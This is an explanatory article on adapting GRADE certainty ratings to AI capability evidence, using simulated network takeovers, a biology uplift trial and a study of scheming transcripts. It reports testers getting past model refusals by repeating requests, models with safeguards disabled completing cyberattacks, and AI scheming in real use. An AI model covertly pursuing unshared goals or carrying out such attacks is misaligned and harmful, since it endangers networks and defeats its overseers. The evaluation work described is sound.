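# GRADE certainty ratings and AI capability claims: proofs of existence, effect estimates and findings of absence

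## What does a GRADE certainty rating measure?

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system that medical reviewers and guideline panels use to rate how much trust a body of evidence deserves. They apply it mostly to evidence about treatments, such as whether a drug prevents strokes and by how much. Evidence about dangerous AI capabilities is often quite different. For example, testers may watch a model complete a hazardous task once, with no comparison group. That record would rate near the bottom of GRADE's scale, even though it may be enough to show that the model can do the task.

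The system comes from the GRADE Working Group, an informal collaboration that began in 2000, when health bodies were grading evidence on a confusing variety of scales. More than 120 organisations from over 20 countries now endorse or use it, according to the group's *What is GRADE?*. The system rates certainty of evidence, also called "quality of evidence" or "confidence in the estimates" in older papers.

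### The question and the four levels

A GRADE assessment begins with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). Reviewers might ask how compression stockings (the intervention), compared with no stockings (the comparison), affect the risk of a blood clot in the leg (the outcome) in people on long flights (the population). They search for every relevant study and pool the results into an effect estimate, the measured difference in the outcome between a group with the intervention and a comparison group without it. They then rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

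They do this separately for each outcome, so a single set of studies can receive several ratings. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) uses the stockings as its worked example. In nine studies with 2,637 passengers, stockings cut symptomless deep clots to about a tenth of the usual risk, and the evidence is rated high. For clots in surface veins, the estimate also favours stockings, but its range of uncertainty extends past "no difference", so the rating is moderate. For swelling, the rating is low because the studies used a scale that nobody had validated and the people measuring it knew who wore stockings.

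At low certainty, the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and at very low certainty it probably is, according to *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), training material from Cochrane, a network that publishes many of the world's systematic reviews.

A certainty rating does not determine how strongly a panel should recommend a treatment. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for lung cancer. High-quality evidence shows that this lengthens life by a few months, but a panel may still recommend it only weakly because the chemotherapy is hard on patients.

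### Where a rating starts

Study design determines the starting level of certainty. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Non-randomised studies start at low, because patients who got the treatment may have differed from those who did not in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully remove. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that both starting points still apply. It is part of a seven-part *BMJ* series that condenses two decades of scattered and partly outdated guidance.

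The starting level varies. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, also starts non-randomised trials at high, and starts only observational studies at low. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in non-randomised studies, count differences between patients when they judge bias rather than in the starting level. Guyatt and colleagues expect both ways of counting these differences to lead to the same rating.

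A case series follows treated patients without an untreated comparison group. Its certainty rating starts at low and almost always drops to very low. A case series is the closest medical equivalent of a single recorded run of an AI model, so such a run would also rate poorly.

### Five reasons to rate down, and two or three to rate up

Reviewers can lower the rating from its starting level for five kinds of problem. A serious problem of one kind usually lowers it by one level, and a very serious one can lower it by two.

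Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting doctors know which patients got the drug. Such flaws can greatly inflate a result. When reviewers pooled trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three sound trials with 1,288 patients showed hospital stays about one day shorter, while six weaker trials with 359 patients showed stays more than four days shorter. The reviewers used only the sound trials and did not need to lower the certainty rating, because those trials carried most of the weight. If the weaker trials had dominated, Guyatt and colleagues would have advised pooling all the trials and lowering the rating by one level.

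Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies. Indirectness means that the studies differ from the review question in their patients or version of the treatment, or that they measure a substitute for the outcome that matters. Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance in small samples. Reviewers judge it from the confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies.

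Publication bias is the hardest to see, because the missing studies are not among those being reviewed. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration judged 38 of 74 registered antidepressant trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive.

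Two of these names have recently changed. *GRADE concept paper 9* (Whaley, Alper and colleagues) reports that "publication bias" is now "dissemination bias", which also covers selective reporting within published studies, and that "risk of bias" is now "limitations in study design and execution". The Core GRADE papers from the same year keep the older names, which most readers will see first.

Reviewers can also move a rating up, mainly for non-randomised studies. The Working Group lists three grounds:

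- a large effect
- a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect
- leftover bias that would have worked against the result, as when sicker patients got the new drug and did better anyway

Guyatt and colleagues retain only the large effect and the gradient. They count an effect as large if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, in which case reviewers consider going up one level. If it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five, reviewers consider going up two. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who sleep on their backs, which is enough to go up one level. The reasoning is that hidden differences between groups seldom produce effects that large.

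A dose-response gradient is weak support for a causal effect because confounding can also produce one. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but smoking was the cause, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

### From a point estimate to a threshold

For years, GRADE's official definition left it unclear what reviewers were supposed to be certain of. In a systematic review, the rating meant confidence that the effect estimate was correct, while in a guideline it meant confidence that the estimate was good enough to support a decision. The review definition is odd if taken literally, because no one believes that a pooled figure of 1.3% is exactly right.

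Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017), in *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, replaced this with a definition that still stands. A rating expresses how certain reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a stated threshold, or inside a stated range. They argue from the patient's choice. Someone willing to take a blood thinner if it lowers the risk of stroke by at least 2 percentage points would make the same choice whether the true reduction is 2.1 or 3 points, so they only need to know whether it is at least 2.

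Their main illustration is a hypothetical drug that prevents major strokes. Pooled trials show an absolute reduction of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap, convenient and free of serious side effects, a panel might recommend it for a reduction as small as 0.5%. The whole interval lies above 0.5%, so the panel has no reason to rate down for imprecision, and the certainty is high if there are no concerns in the other four domains.

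Now suppose the same drug also causes heart attacks in an extra 0.5% of patients. The panel would then want a larger benefit, perhaps a stroke reduction of at least 1%. The estimate of 1.3% is still above that threshold, but the interval extends below it, so the certainty falls to moderate. The stroke data are the same, but the claim being rated has changed from "the drug prevents strokes in at least 0.5% of patients" to "the drug prevents strokes in at least 1% of patients".

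The threshold also changes the rating in a real example. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses trials in which corticosteroids for pneumonia led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If the question is whether the treatment saves any lives, reviewers do not rate down for imprecision. If the smallest reduction worth having is 10 deaths per 1,000, they rate down because the interval crosses that threshold, but they would not if it were 5 per 1,000.

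This kind of rating therefore applies to both the evidence and a claim about where the effect lies. Reviewers who publish "moderate certainty" without their threshold have not fully stated the claim they rated.

Ranges work the same way but have two edges. Hultcrantz and colleagues consider patients who take two anti-clotting drugs for longer after getting a stent in a heart artery. Longer treatment led to about 8 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, with an interval from 2 to 12. If a "small" effect means 4 to 11 fewer, the interval extends past both edges. The trials also disagreed, with results ranging from a halving of the risk to a slight increase. Certainty that the effect is small is therefore low, rated down one level for imprecision and one for inconsistency.

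Reviewers don't calculate a probability when they rate certainty. The confidence interval accounts only for chance. Concerns about bias or missing studies widen or shift the range of plausible effects, and Hultcrantz and colleagues concede that this range is hard to specify exactly. They consider a Bayesian approach worth pursuing because it would give an explicit probability that the effect exceeds the threshold, but they don't adopt it because guideline developers seldom use it.

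The 2017 paper also sorted thresholds by how much context went into them. A "fully contextualized" threshold came from weighing all the important benefits and harms together, as with the stroke drug that causes heart attacks. A "partly contextualized" rating concerned whether the effect on one outcome was, for example, small or moderate. A "noncontextualized" rating needed no judgement about what patients value. Later papers used these labels inconsistently and some users found them confusing, so *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025), also known as GRADE Guidance 41, dropped them. It kept the threshold definition, and reviewers now say which threshold or range they chose.

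For everyday use, Core GRADE offers two thresholds. One is no effect, and the other is the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would regard as important. When an estimate is very close to zero, *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, by Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues, advises reviewers to rate their certainty in "little or no effect" instead.

The Working Group's current wording covers associations and the accuracy of diagnostic tests as well as treatment effects. The group has a separate definition for qualitative research, where the rating expresses how well a finding represents the phenomenon under study. Neither definition obviously covers a claim only that something *can* happen.

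### How testers find out what a model can do

Some AI studies compare people who have a model with people who don't, but most capability tests have no comparison group. Testers assemble a task set, which is a collection of problems with a rule for scoring each answer. A problem might be to exploit a flaw in a piece of software or to find a mistake in a laboratory procedure. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers usually put it inside a scaffold, the surrounding software and tools that let it run code, search the web, keep notes and recover from errors. They also choose the prompts, how much computing to use and how many retries to allow, and they sometimes fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. All this work to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation. Because a model's output varies between runs, testers repeat each task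 and report a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under one stated setup. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 100 attempts has a success rate of 3%, and a better scaffold or more computing might raise that figure considerably. A test in which the capability never appears gives a null result.

A success rate is a single proportion, so it gives a reviewer no difference between groups to compare with a threshold. Comparing it with another success rate, such as that of an older model or a person working unaided, would produce an effect estimate, but that estimate would answer a different question from whether the model can do the task.

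No published work seems to apply GRADE to claims about AI risk. The medical guidance and the writing on AI evaluation have developed separately, so any comparison has to draw on both. The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches" and asks anyone who claims to have used the system to consider all eight domains, use its definitions of the certainty levels, and describe how they found and appraised the evidence. An assessor who changes the rules to suit AI demonstrations may produce something useful, but should not call the result a GRADE rating.

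## Which AI risk claims say that something can happen, and which say how much?

The claim that a model "can break into a company network" could mean that it did so once in a test, that it succeeds nearly every time, that it would do so without being asked, or that people who lack the skill to break in can do so with its help. Only the last meaning compares people who have the model with people who don't, which is the kind of comparison a GRADE assessment assumes. The others concern what the model itself does, and the evidence needed to support them ranges from a single good recording to a large sample of everyday use.

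### Four claims about the same task

For a given model and a task with a scoring rule, p(e) is the model's success rate under elicitation setup e. An assessor has to decide which setups count, and E is the set of permitted setups.

| Claim | In notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | p(e) > f for some e in E | At least one permitted setup brings the success rate above a stated floor, f |
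| It does the task reliably | p(e) ≥ h for some e in E | At least one permitted setup brings the success rate up to a high bar, h, such as 90% |
| It tends to do it unprompted | p(u) ≥ t, where u is ordinary use | The behaviour occurs at a rate of at least t when nobody asks for it |
| It helps people do more | q₁ − q₀ > d | The success rate of people with the model (q₁) exceeds that of people with the tools they would otherwise use (q₀) by more than d |

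The claim that a model can do the task is an existence claim. The claim that it can't, meaning that p(e) is at or below f for every e in E, is an absence claim. "Propensity" means how readily a model does something unprompted, and "uplift" means how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

If a model does a task reliably, or does it unprompted often enough to meet the minimum rate that counts as capability, then it can do the task. But a model that can do a task may not do it reliably or unprompted. Uplift is separate, because a model may help with a task that it cannot do alone. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of a model that cannot create malware but that inexperienced programmers can use to create it. This is still a claim about what people can do with a model. A claim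 of uplift would add that these programmers would have done worse without it.

To show that a model can do a task, testers may use the best setup they can find. Propensity depends on the setups that occur in ordinary use, and uplift depends on the prompts users write themselves. A better scaffold may therefore greatly raise a laboratory success rate without giving an untrained person any more help.

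The answer can depend on the choice of E. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to find a way to tell two kinds of particle apart in a physics simulation. When the question was open-ended, none of 5 runs found a timing measure that worked across the tested range. When the prompt included the formula for such a measure, all 5 runs reproduced it. Eulig concludes that discovery and execution are different capabilities. A prompt with the formula is a fair test of whether the model can apply the measure, but it doesn't belong in E if the claim is that the model can discover the measure.

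### Why the floor has to be above chance

If the floor were zero, almost every existence claim would be true. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token (the word fragments that language models read and write) at random from its vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working exploit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 20-token exploit is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ per attempt. So p(e) is above zero, but nobody would learn anything from the claim that UNIFORM can write exploits.

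The success rate from guessing varies with the task and the setup. On a test with four options per question, a single guess is right 25% of the time, and at least one of three independent guesses is right 58% of the time. A model's score has to be above the guessing rate for its setup to be evidence of capability. Random output would practically never take over a well-protected network, so a single success at that task rules out chance.

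How far above chance to set the floor depends partly on the harm and partly on the consequences of a failed attempt. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, people may be concerned if the model produces them in any situation. If an attack works one time in ten, someone who can make 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success.

Those attempts may be cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, put the price of one long simulated attack by Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. If a network's defenders would notice the early failures, the same 10% is worth much less to the attacker, so a higher floor makes sense.

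A floor well above chance also raises the number of successes testers need to show that a model exceeds it. Suppose the floor, f, is 5%. A model whose true success rate is exactly 5% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, so one success does not show that a model is above the floor. A model at the floor would succeed three or more times in ten only about 1% of the time.

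### What it is for a model to have a capability

The existence claim resembles what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they think machine-learning practitioners already use. On this analysis, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the surrounding software and the rule for choosing among possible outputs. Here, "model" means only the architecture and trained parameters.

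A new prompt therefore changes the model's performance but not its capabilities. They compare this to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and still has that ability in a badly lit room, even though he gets several wrong there. But when scaffolding becomes especially complex, they would count the result as a new model.

They object to the orthodox analysis because success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is right, but the chatbot has not done the addition. If a model has memorised a benchmark's answers from its training data, its correct answers are equally poor evidence that it can solve the problems.

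So they add a condition. A model has the capability if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They call this "trying" but do not claim that models have intentions. Their test is behavioural. The output should change if the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same if the tester only rewords the question. Testers then discard the outputs that fail and judge reliability from the rest.

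The condition is useful for hazardous tasks because models often decline them, and a refusal is not a failed attempt. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, occasionally refused cyber tasks when AISI tested it, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. Counting those refusals as failures would have understated what the model can do. However, discarding outputs leaves fewer to assess, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" only on a narrow range of questions.

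It is less clear that coincidence matters when the concern is harm. A break-in harms a company just as much if the model recited an exploit it had memorised. Harding and Sharadin partly allow for this, since they accept that a model can have an ability specific to one environment if it has memorised every case it will meet there. Whether a memorised answer counts as evidence therefore depends on the claim. It is good evidence that a model can supply a particular dangerous text, but poor evidence that it can attack an unfamiliar network.

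An existence claim needs a verified demonstration. This means a recorded success at a task that testers specified in advance, with checks that rule out outside help, cheating, leaked answers and scoring errors.

### One success and any number of failures

An existence claim has the form "there is". In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper concluded that such a statement cannot be falsified if it has no limits of place or time. One white raven proves that there are white ravens, but no number of black ravens refutes this, because a white one may be living somewhere nobody has looked. The reverse holds for universal statements such as "all ravens are black", which one white raven refutes and no number of black ravens proves.

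If a demonstration is verified and could not have happened by chance, it proves that some permitted setup succeeds. A finite number of failures cannot prove that no setup succeeds, because an untried prompt or a larger budget may still work. The failures only put an upper limit on the success rate under the setup that produced them.

An assessor can make the claim easier to refute by shrinking E. If E contains one scaffold with a fixed budget, a long run of failures counts heavily against the claim that the model can do the task. But an attacker will not keep to that scaffold or budget, so the narrower claim may be of little use to defenders.

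### A simulated network attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), it gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

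The first completed attempt was enough to show that the model can take over a small, weakly defended system when it is told to attack and has access to the network, because a 32-step takeover is very unlikely to succeed by luck. This is a fairly narrow claim. AISI noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

The same ten attempts show much less about the success rate. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development finished 6 of 10. The table below adds AISI's later results and gives a 95% interval for each success rate, calculated from the counts alone with the exact binomial method.

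| Model | Simulated network | Completed attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
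| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the later checkpoint is better at this particular network, even though successes rose from 3 to 6. The intervals overlap widely, and Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37 for the difference, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Counts can also differ between reports, as when The Decoder, a technology news site, gave 2 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while AISI's May figures have 3 in 10. Either count is enough to establish that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack.

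The rates are also specific to one token budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit and expected further gains beyond it. On a separate set of shorter tasks, the testers capped GPT-5.5 at 2.5 million tokens. It solved five of the six longest on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once they removed the cap.

In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI interpreted this result cautiously, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts and may never have reached the industrial ones. By May, a later checkpoint had completed the attack three times. That checkpoint has different parameters, so its success does not prove that the April version could have done the same with better elicitation. But a conclusion from the April result that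 Mythos Preview in general could not complete the attack would have been wrong within weeks.

The newest result, from December, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

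These runs also begin to support a claim of reliability, though how strongly depends on the success rate being claimed. A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time, and testers would need 36 straight successes to raise the lower end of the interval above 90%.

The test conditions also limit what the models were shown to be reliable at. A misconfigured router let them reach internal services from the start, so they began closer to a position of assumed compromise than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards and that the network had automated protection but no security team responding to the attack.

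Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". The word "any" matters as much as "reliably", because twelve runs against one network are good evidence about that network but only one example for judging others.

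AISI wants people to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is right for the existence claim, since a better setup could only add to what testers have already seen the models do. But the findings don't show that the models would do as well against a defended network.

### What models do when nobody asks

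AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, so its success is not evidence that the model would attack a network on its own initiative. Research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users do not share, has the same problem. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) observe in *Scheming in the wild* that experiments may show only a capability that researchers can bring out with deliberate prompting, and that experiments cannot establish how common scheming is in real use.

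Instead, they collected transcripts that users had posted on X. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They treat individual cases as proof that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, and one sound transcript is enough for that purpose. How much such anecdotes reveal about propensity is disputed.

p(u) cannot be estimated from the collection, because nobody knows how many sessions the 698 incidents came from, and people post the strange ones. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. This suggests that more discussion of scheming doesn't fully explain the increase, but heavier use of AI agents could also have contributed. To estimate p(u), researchers would need a sample of all sessions, including those without incidents.

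### Measuring uplift in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured uplift in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The other 76 could use the web but not AI tools.

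Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

Unlike the network tests, this study has all the elements GRADE requires: a population (novices), an intervention (models plus the web), a comparison (the web alone) and an outcome (completing the core tasks). Four of the 77 people with models completed the tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was with the web alone, or more than doubled it.

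The interval is wide because few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures favoured the group with models. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true multiple is above 1. That is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, though weaker than if they had planned the analysis from the start.

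As in medicine, the conclusion depends on the threshold. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, so a reader can't be sure whether the models helped at all. But a reader who would worry only about a fivefold increase can be fairly confident that these models did not provide one for these people and tasks.

The result reflects the models of summer 2025, which have since improved, and participants who had only four hours of training in using them. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

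### Why one assisted success cannot show uplift

Suppose that Hong and colleagues had recruited only the 77 people with models and published a careful record of one of the four who finished. The record would have verified that a novice with a model can complete the core tasks. It would not have shown that the model made the difference, though many readers would have taken it that way. In the actual study, five people in the group without models also finished. At that group's success rate, about five of the 77 would have been expected to finish without a model.

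Nobody saw what the four would have done without the models. Uplift is the average difference between a person's result with the model and the same person's result without it, but we see only one of these results for each person. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomisation gets around it by making the groups alike on average, so the group without the model shows roughly how the other group would have done without it.

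Assuming a baseline, for example that hardly any novice could do a task alone, is not a reliable substitute for a comparison group. In the trial, 6.6% of people without models completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8%, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12%. But far more people grew cells without models than the researchers had expected.

AISI's network tests have no control group. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so the uplift is still unknown after 23 straight successes. An expert might have broken into the same network without the models, and a beginner might not have known what to ask them for.

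## What happens when one demonstration is rated by GRADE's rules?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A reviewer could use that record to support the claim that the model can take over the network, or the claim that it succeeds about 30% of the time. Both claims get very low certainty if the reviewer applies GRADE's rules literally, but if the reviewer considers why each rule exists, the first gets high certainty and the second gets low.

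Each claim needs a threshold or a range before anyone can rate it. Here, "can do this" means the success rate is above 5% under at least one permitted setup, and "about 30%" means the rate is between 20% and 40% under the setup AISI used. Another reviewer could reasonably choose other figures.

### Does an uncontrolled series have to start low?

Ten attempts with no comparison group are equivalent to a case series, which GRADE almost always rates as very low certainty. Guyatt and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate of a treatment's effect requires untreated patients from the same period. Patients often recover without help, so a doctor who treats ten people and sees three recover has learned little about the treatment. Core GRADE's standard wording for very low certainty is "We are very uncertain about whether treatment has a benefit". A reviewer who adapted that sentence would write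 that they are very uncertain whether the model can take over the network, even though three takeovers were recorded.

The reason for starting the rating at low doesn't apply here, because a network isn't taken over unless someone attacks it. Random commands would not be enough either. Even if an agent typing at random had a 50% chance of getting past each of the 32 steps, which is generous, it would finish about once in 4 billion attempts.

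Guyatt and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning in a special case. Using an administrative database of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, researchers counted those admitted to hospital with intestinal bleeding or a perforation within 30 days. They had no comparison group, but these events rarely happen spontaneously in any 30-day period. Guyatt and colleagues therefore consider the results (1.64 bleeds and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 people) to have the same low risk of bias as those of a rigorous randomised trial. They reserve the exception for harms that only people who receive the treatment can suffer. A takeover of a test network is similar, since it can't happen without an attacker. A reviewer could reasonably start both claims at high.

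The exception covers only tasks with a baseline near zero. It doesn't cover multiple-choice tests or the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, in which some novices succeeded without a model. For tasks like these, GRADE is right to give a series without a comparison group a low starting level, at least if the claim is about what the model added.

GRADE's upgrade for large effects is only a partial remedy. Claude Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts at The Last Ones and never finished. After the usual correction for a zero count, Mythos Preview's success rate is 7 times that of Opus 4.6, above the fivefold threshold at which reviewers consider raising the rating two levels. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 120, and Guyatt and colleagues want the interval to exclude effects smaller than the threshold. They also consider the upgrade only for evidence they have not already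 rated down to very low. More attempts might justify the upgrade, but the higher rating would then apply to the claim that Mythos Preview does better than Opus 4.6.

### The five domains

**Risk of bias.** Guyatt and colleagues point out that when the outcome of a drug trial is death, reviewers worry less about whether the assessors knew who got the drug, because death is hard to misjudge. The outcome here is similar, because testers can check whether the attacker got the data out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the attacker's objective on this network as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database.

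Verification has to rule out the remaining concerns, such as outside help. A problem of this kind can weaken the evidence far more than a downgrade of one or two levels would. If a tester had typed in a missing password during all three successful attempts, the record would not support the existence claim at all.

The direction of a bias also matters. In trials that added primaquine to a malaria treatment, the doctors knew who was getting the extra drug, so they were more likely to blame it for any symptoms. The pooled results still leaned towards fewer adverse events with primaquine. That bias could not explain the result, so the reviewers did not lower the certainty rating. Similarly, AISI's token limit probably held Mythos Preview back, so the "about 30%" figure applies only to that budget, but the limit gives no reason to doubt that the model can do the task.

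In GRADE, **inconsistency** means disagreement between studies, and Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, do not rate down for it when there is only one study. The seven failures occurred within a single series, so they affect the precision of the success rate.

Real inconsistency would need a second series of attempts. Suppose another team tested the same model with a plainer scaffold and failed all 90 attempts. The estimates of the model's success rate would then be 30% and 0%, with 95% intervals that don't overlap, which is good reason to rate down certainty in that rate unless the scaffolds explain the gap. The failures would be no reason to rate down the claim that some permitted setup works, because the first team's setup still works.

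**Imprecision.** The interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts (7% to 65%) extends past both ends of the 20–40% range, which is a reason to rate the "about 30%" claim down by two levels. More attempts would fix this fairly easily. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would run from 21% to 40%. Those 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 at AISI's price for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly $85 per attempt, though Mythos Preview may be more expensive.

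For the existence claim, the lower end of the interval matters most. It is 6.7%, just above the 5% floor, so the reviewer doesn't need to rate down. If the reviewer had set the floor at 10%, the interval would cross it and the rating would fall.

One GRADE rule could still count against the small sample. When an effect is implausibly large, Guyatt and colleagues consider rating down even if the interval doesn't cross the threshold, because large effects in small early trials often fail to replicate. To judge whether a sample is too small, they use a standard calculation that starts from the control group's event rate and assumes a relative change of 20% or 25%. A network that nobody attacks has an event rate of zero, so the assumed change is also zero and the calculation gives no answer. The concern behind the rule is also weaker here, because luck can make a drug look good in a small trial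 but can't plausibly produce a 32-step takeover.

**Publication bias.** Unpublished failures can distort a success rate as badly as they distorted the published evidence on antidepressants. If testers had made 100 attempts at the network and published only ten, including the only three successes, readers would believe the success rate was 30% when it was 3% across all attempts.

Even if the three takeovers came from 100 attempts, they would still show that the model could do the task in the sense of beating chance. But 3 successes in 100 do not show a success rate above 5%. Hidden failures under the same setup therefore matter when an existence claim requires a success rate well above chance. Hidden failures under other setups don't refute the claim, though they can make the best setup look better than it is. AISI reported ten attempts and nothing suggests that there were more, so a GRADE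 reviewer would record publication bias as "undetected".

**Indirectness** applies fully to both claims. Testers of an existence claim may choose the best setup, but they can't swap the task for another one. Taking over a simulated network is a different task from taking over a real company's network, so success at the first is only indirect evidence about the second.

Zero Energy, the harder simulated network in the December results, differed from real company networks in many ways. Help Net Security reports that the testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly with their virtual machines. The systems had only the software patches available before September 2026. The network had no real users, none of the old equipment that builds up in a working company, and no cloud identity provider, although most organisations rely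 on one. However, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The Last Ones had no active defenders, so rating down two levels seems fair if the claim is about a well-defended company. If the claim is about small, poorly secured companies that an attacker has already entered, rating down one level or not at all would be easier to justify.

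| Step | "It can do this" (above 5% under some permitted setup) | "It succeeds about 30% of the time" (20–40% under the tested setup) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal rating of an uncontrolled series | Very low | Very low |
| Starting level if the baseline is near zero | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change if verified | No change if verified |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change, as there is one series |
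| Imprecision | No change | Down two levels |
| Publication bias | No change | No change |
| **Certainty for the test network** | **High** | **Low** |
| Indirectness for a well-defended company | Down two levels | Down at least one level |
| **Certainty for a well-defended company** | **Low** | **Very low** |

### The case for a threshold at no effect

A defender of GRADE could argue that its existing rules allow the high rating in this table. If reviewers set their threshold at no effect, the claim "the model can take over the network" becomes "using the model raises the chance of a takeover above zero".

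GRADE reviewers normally choose a threshold to suit the question, as Hultcrantz and colleagues did with their hypothetical stroke drug. Cochrane's *When to rate down the certainty of evidence*, which describes a training session for reviewers, advises them to rate down only when a concern creates reasonable doubt that the true effect lies within the target. *GRADE guidance 36* notes that the same evidence can receive different ratings for inconsistency, depending on the target.

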